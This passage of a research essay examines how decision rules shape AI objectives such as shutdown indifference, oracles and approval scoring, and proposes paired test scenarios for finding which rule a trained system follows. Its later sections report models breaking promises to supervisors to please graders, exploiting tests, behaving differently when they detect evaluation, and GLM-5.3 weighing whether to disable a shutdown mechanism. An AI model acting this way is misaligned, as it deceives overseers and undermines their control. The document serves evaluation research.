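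- The agent has to recognise other agents. If its model represents a person as a collection of neurons, none of which is an agent, it can manipulate that person as usual.

One commenter describes a further problem with copies, in which an adversary runs 1,000 simulations of the agent and rewards a particular action in each. The program that pays the reward can be too simple to count as an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut the causal link from the agent's decision to that program. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 versions, a reward of 1 in each simulation outweighs any real-world loss smaller than 1,000.

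LCDT doesn't protect the fish either, because each copy takes the other 99 decisions as given. LCDT also has to use causal counterfactuals, because an agent that cut the same arrows but evaluated its choice by a logical counterfactual could still expect its simulated copy's output to change with its own, and the operators' decision to change as a result.

### Failures that logical counterfactuals add and remove

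Causal agents can also be manipulated with threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who can predict an agent perfectly and has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if the agent is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than the damage, so a causal agent pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases it. As with the transparent boxes, the agent mainly needs to choose its policy without updating on the threat, so an intervention on the policy can also work.

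| Situation | Causal decision rule | Logical decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies, with a penalty based on the program's output | kills the fish | idles |
| Blackmail based on a prediction | pays | refuses, if it chooses a policy |
| Shutdown based on a simulation | reveals the shortcut | may behave well only for the simulation |
| Two oracles with separate random events | stay honest if they expect honesty | may cooperate against people |
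| Exact copies with zero-sum scores | have a reason to be honest | are indifferent to honesty |

By the attribution test, the logical decision rule causes the failures in the last three rows and prevents those in the first two. A logical counterfactual written into the objective has different effects from the decision rule. It produced a penalty for the factories when an intervention on one copy produced none, and it corrected the two oracles that had converged on 10.4. Designers who don't know which decision rule a system will use can look for objectives that work under either, such as one that supposes no shutdown is scheduled, or one that uses the same random event for every oracle and ensures they all know the event is shared.

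## Checking which counterfactual a trained system acts on

The agents discussed so far maximise the objective their designers wrote, but a trained system may not. Training scores behaviour with the designers' formula and reinforces whatever scores well, so it doesn't separate systems that behave alike in training but calculate different things. If nothing in training copies the system, predicts it or shares a cause with its choices, all three decision rules recommend the same actions. Likewise, if people in training press the shutdown button at random, conditioning on the button being unpressed gives the same numbers as intervening to keep it unpressed.

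### What reinforcement learners converge to

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common type of learner in environments that respond to its policy as well as its actions. The learner estimates the reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

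The first example is a self-driving car. Suppose it drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others, and the careful days go better. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. But once many such cars drive carefully every day, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and will start cutting them off. The experiment misses this change because it measures the effect of driving carefully for a day, with other drivers' expectations unchanged.

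The paper also includes a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, which knows p, puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. The transparent box always holds 5.

```
Taking one box:        10p
Taking both boxes:     10p + 5
Following the policy:  p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p
```

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever p is. The learner's estimates come to reflect this, so it takes both boxes more often, p falls, and it ends up earning 5.

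Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best one given that it follows that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. If some other action were better, the learner would discover this by exploring and would switch. A learner that stops exploring too early can get stuck taking one box.

The same learner would take one box if the predictor forecast each individual choice. With forecasts that are right 90% of the time, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The learner compares the average rewards that followed each action, so whether it looks causal or evidential depends on what the predictor tracks.

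If the 100 factory copies from the last section each explored independently and learned this way from their own rewards, they would behave like causal agents. Each would learn to run, and the fish would die even if the objective used a logical counterfactual.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in whichever of two cities he expects the traveller to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its highest-rated action except for occasional exploration can't follow that policy, so its policy keeps changing. A single test at the end of training could therefore be misleading.

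Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, to later work. Developers often use these methods to train language models. In the Newcomb's problem above, the policy's reward changes at a rate of 5 as p increases. This rate is the sum of −5, because the agent takes one box more often, and +10, because the predictor fills the box more often. The basic policy-gradient method treats the rewards as fixed, so it measures only the −5 and also moves towards taking both boxes.

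Learners that assign values to whole policies can avoid this problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that evaluates policies more directly, but only for small problems with few outcomes.

### When the overseer's decision theory prevails

An approval-directed agent chooses actions to maximise the score an overseer gives it. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory describes such an agent's behaviour. The overseer estimates an action's value as either E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], and the agent has its own way of choosing the action with the highest expected score.

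The answer depends on what the overseer sees. In case B of the inspection example, a training feature influenced both the request and the grant. If the overseer sees only whether the agent requested an inspection, and scores by conditioning, the agent gets 8 for requesting and 1 for skipping. Since the score depends only on the action, even a causal agent requests one.

If the overseer also sees whether the agent got the grant, both of the overseer's formulas give the same score, equal to what the agent received. The agent's choice then depends on which rule the agent itself uses, because the two rules give different probabilities of getting the grant if it requests one.

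| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees only the request | Overseer sees the grant too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Evidential | requests | skips |
| Causal | Causal | skips | skips |
| Evidential | Evidential | requests | requests |
| Evidential | Causal | skips | requests |

After the agent has acted, even causal decision theorists agree that conditioning gives the best estimate of how well things went. But if a causal overseer scores the agent by that estimate, this can make the agent choose evidentially. To make it choose causally, the overseer has to give less accurate scores.

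Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer score actions before seeing any results, though this may slow learning. Decoupled approval and *MONA* already rely on such judgements, so their designers should decide which counterfactual the overseer uses when judging an action. If the overseer bases the score on both the action and its results, its decision theory and the agent's need to match. These conclusions assume that the agent already has a model of the world and succeeds in maximising its score.

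### Acting by conditioning on success

Some systems choose actions without estimating the reward of each one. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the situation and the total reward that followed. Its users enter a high target reward, which in effect conditions the prediction on success, and the system takes the predicted action.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what goes wrong with a small gamble. The data contain three actions in equal numbers, two of which matter when the target is 1:

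| Action | Average reward | Chance of getting exactly 1 | Share of records with a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Gamble | −2.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The model copies the proportions in the last column, so it gambles one time in three. Its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, while never gambling would give 1. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

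Higher targets can make the problem worse. If only lottery winners in the data earned 1,000,000, a model given that target always buys a ticket. The shutdown agent with the 2015 formula bought a ticket for much the same reason. Both calculations ignore the cases where the ticket loses.

Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably reaches a target only if, once we know the actions, learning that an episode reached the target doesn't change the probabilities of the chance events in it. Their repair sorts the recorded episodes into groups that reveal nothing about those events, and replaces each episode's reward with its group's average. In the gambling example, grouping episodes by action gives the sure thing an average reward of 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a target of 1 now selects the sure thing. In their experiments, the repair raised the best average score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the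 gambling example and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum is also 1.

A model can also wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model has no information about the prize's location, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability one to having found the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so the probability stays at one half.

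A designer can therefore write do(a) in an objective while the predictive model still conditions on a. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model either to condition on a or to treat it as an intervention, depending on whether its error signals are factual or counterfactual. Conditioning by mistake matters less when the model can observe what the expert knew.

Researchers have since proposed other fixes for systems that condition on success. A 2022 method called Dichotomy of Control is meant to separate what an agent can control from what it can't, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) adapts the Decision Transformer to unpredictable traffic. Current language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, then learn from rewards for their own actions. The second stage gives them evidence about what their actions cause,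 but none of the theorems above shows which decision rule the two stages together produce.

### What a model's answers reveal

Language models can discuss decision theory, so one could ask them what they would do. Oesterheld and others published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. A model's answers may not predict its behaviour, however, because it was trained on many discussions of Newcomb's problem and may repeat one of them. The question may also leave out whether the predictor tracks the act or the policy, a difference that was enough to reverse the behaviour of Bell's learner.

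A model may know the right answer and still not act on it. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites recent incidents as some evidence that a model can explain what an action would lead to without that information affecting its choice. Hudson's language-model test described the counterfactual in the prompt, so it couldn't show whether a model would use it unprompted.

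A model may also answer strategically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that had to choose between what users wanted and what its grader wanted. The model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Someone who read only its final choice would wrongly conclude that it put users ahead of the grader.

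### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They train two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then do the same task, so a difference in their behaviour shows the effect of the belief.

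They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

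The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Its behaviour changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, training it to exploit its tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

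So when a designer puts a counterfactual in an objective, the model's behaviour may depend on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader calculates E[U_N | do(not pressed)] but the model believes the grader conditions on "not pressed", the model may build the arm anyway. However, the experiment doesn't show which decision rule the model uses. A causal agent might break the promise to obtain the reward, and an evidential agent might also break it, because doing so is good evidence that a reward is coming.

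### Acting with future models in mind

The objectives that score one step at a time assume that the agent ignores everything after that step. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes considers later effects. It occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output and that its actions could therefore change how later models behave. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tasks didn't mention training.

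*AI Trung Quốc có thể 'giả vờ ngoan' để qua mặt đánh giá*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress (2026), describes two cases involving GLM-5.3. In one, the model could have passed a faulty test without answering correctly, but declined because a wrong answer might harm its successor. In the other, it considered disabling an automatic shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but decided this would set a dangerous precedent for future AI systems. Apollo found no such reasoning in five other open models over 8,000 runs, but warned that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

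The model behaved well in both cases, and Højmark and Newman say it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning and behave well in training to keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and graders during reinforcement learning.

The word "precedent" could refer to any of three connections between a model's choice and what other models do. A causal agent would care about future models only if developers might train them on this transcript. An evidential agent could treat its choice as a sign of how similar models behave, and a logical agent could suppose that every copy of its program chooses the same way. Deleting the transcript would remove the first connection but not the other two. GLM-5.3 sometimes writes about what kind of agent it wants to be, which fits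 all three, so we can't tell from its written reasoning which connection it acts on.

### Objectives that depend on ignorance

Several earlier objectives work only if the agent can't tell which case it is in. If Taylor's agent could tell that the three-sided die had no effect, the objective would no longer constrain it. An oracle that knew people would read its answer would gain nothing from being accurate.

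This failure depends on whether the agent can tell tests from real use. A general suspicion of being in a test doesn't cause it, because Taylor's agent already acts as if it is in one of the rare cases that count. Suppose half of all runs are tests. A model that suspects a test 90% of the time, both in tests and in real use, has learned nothing about which case it is in. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real runs, its guess is right 90% of the time, and it can behave differently in each case.

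It can be hard to tell whether a model identifies its situation as a test. OpenAI reports that, by the end of a training run focused on capabilities, some reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell. A model may also correctly identify a safety test but follow dangerous instructions because it wrongly predicts that obedience will score well. Designers therefore need to compare behaviour across the cases directly.

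### Paired scenarios

One can test which decision rule a system uses by giving it scenarios that differ only in how an action is connected to a benefit. The inspection example provides two such scenarios, and two more are easy to add. In all four, requesting an inspection has a value of −1 and a grant of extra trust has a value of 10.

- **No connection:** the developers toss a coin to decide on the grant.
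- **Causal:** the developers see the agent's choice first, then make the grant to 90% of agents that request an inspection and 10% of those that don't.
- **Evidential:** a training feature influences both the request and the grant, as in case B.
- **Logical:** the developers decide by running a copy of the agent, as in case A.

| Decision rule | No connection | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
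| Conditioning | skips | requests | requests | requests |
| Intervention | skips | requests | skips | skips |
| Logical counterfactual | skips | requests | skips | requests |

Each rule produces a different row. A system that requests an inspection when a coin decides the grant must be doing so for some reason other than the grant, and one that skips the inspection in the causal scenario has probably misunderstood the scenario.

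Two of the scenarios need extra care. A causal agent that thinks it might be the copy will also request, so the real agent should see an irrelevant detail that the copy didn't, such as a different date. In the evidential scenario, an agent that conditions but can detect its own inclination will skip, as Eells argued. A version of the termite letter is a useful second test, because self-knowledge doesn't remove the correlation in that case.

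Raising the penalty for making the request shows how much weight the system gives to each connection. An agent that fully counts a connection should keep requesting until the penalty reaches 8, the value of raising the chance of the grant from 0.1 to 0.9. One that ignores the connection should not request if there is any penalty.

A different set of scenarios can test which counterfactual a system has learned as part of its objective. In the coin example, suppose shutdown is worth nothing and building an arm costs 1. One arm presses the button if the coin lands tails, and another presses it at random half the time. The system can also take the earlier bet, which costs 1 and pays 20 if people try to press the button but it stays up.

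| What the system maximises | Arm that presses on tails | Arm that presses at random | Bet on a failed press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward given that nobody presses | builds it (9 against 5) | doesn't (4 against 5) | refuses |
| Reward with the button held up | doesn't (4 against 5) | doesn't (4 against 5) | accepts |
| Reward it actually receives | doesn't | doesn't | refuses |

If the results don't match the intended formula, designers can add scenarios like these to training, but they should keep others for later tests, because a system that has learned the right answers to a few scenarios may not have learned the rule behind them.

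The scenarios should appear inside ordinary tasks, with details that don't resemble a famous puzzle. Designers can use separate runs to check whether the system understands the connection, for example by asking whether the copy's choice would have been different. If the system might recognise a description in the prompt as a test, designers can adapt Højmark's method by training two copies of the system on documents that describe the same correlation but give different causes for it.

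Small differences take many runs to detect. If a system makes the request about half the time, a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference requires roughly 400 runs of each scenario. Repeating the tests during training is also worthwhile, because o3's sensitivity to its grader changed so much over a single training run.
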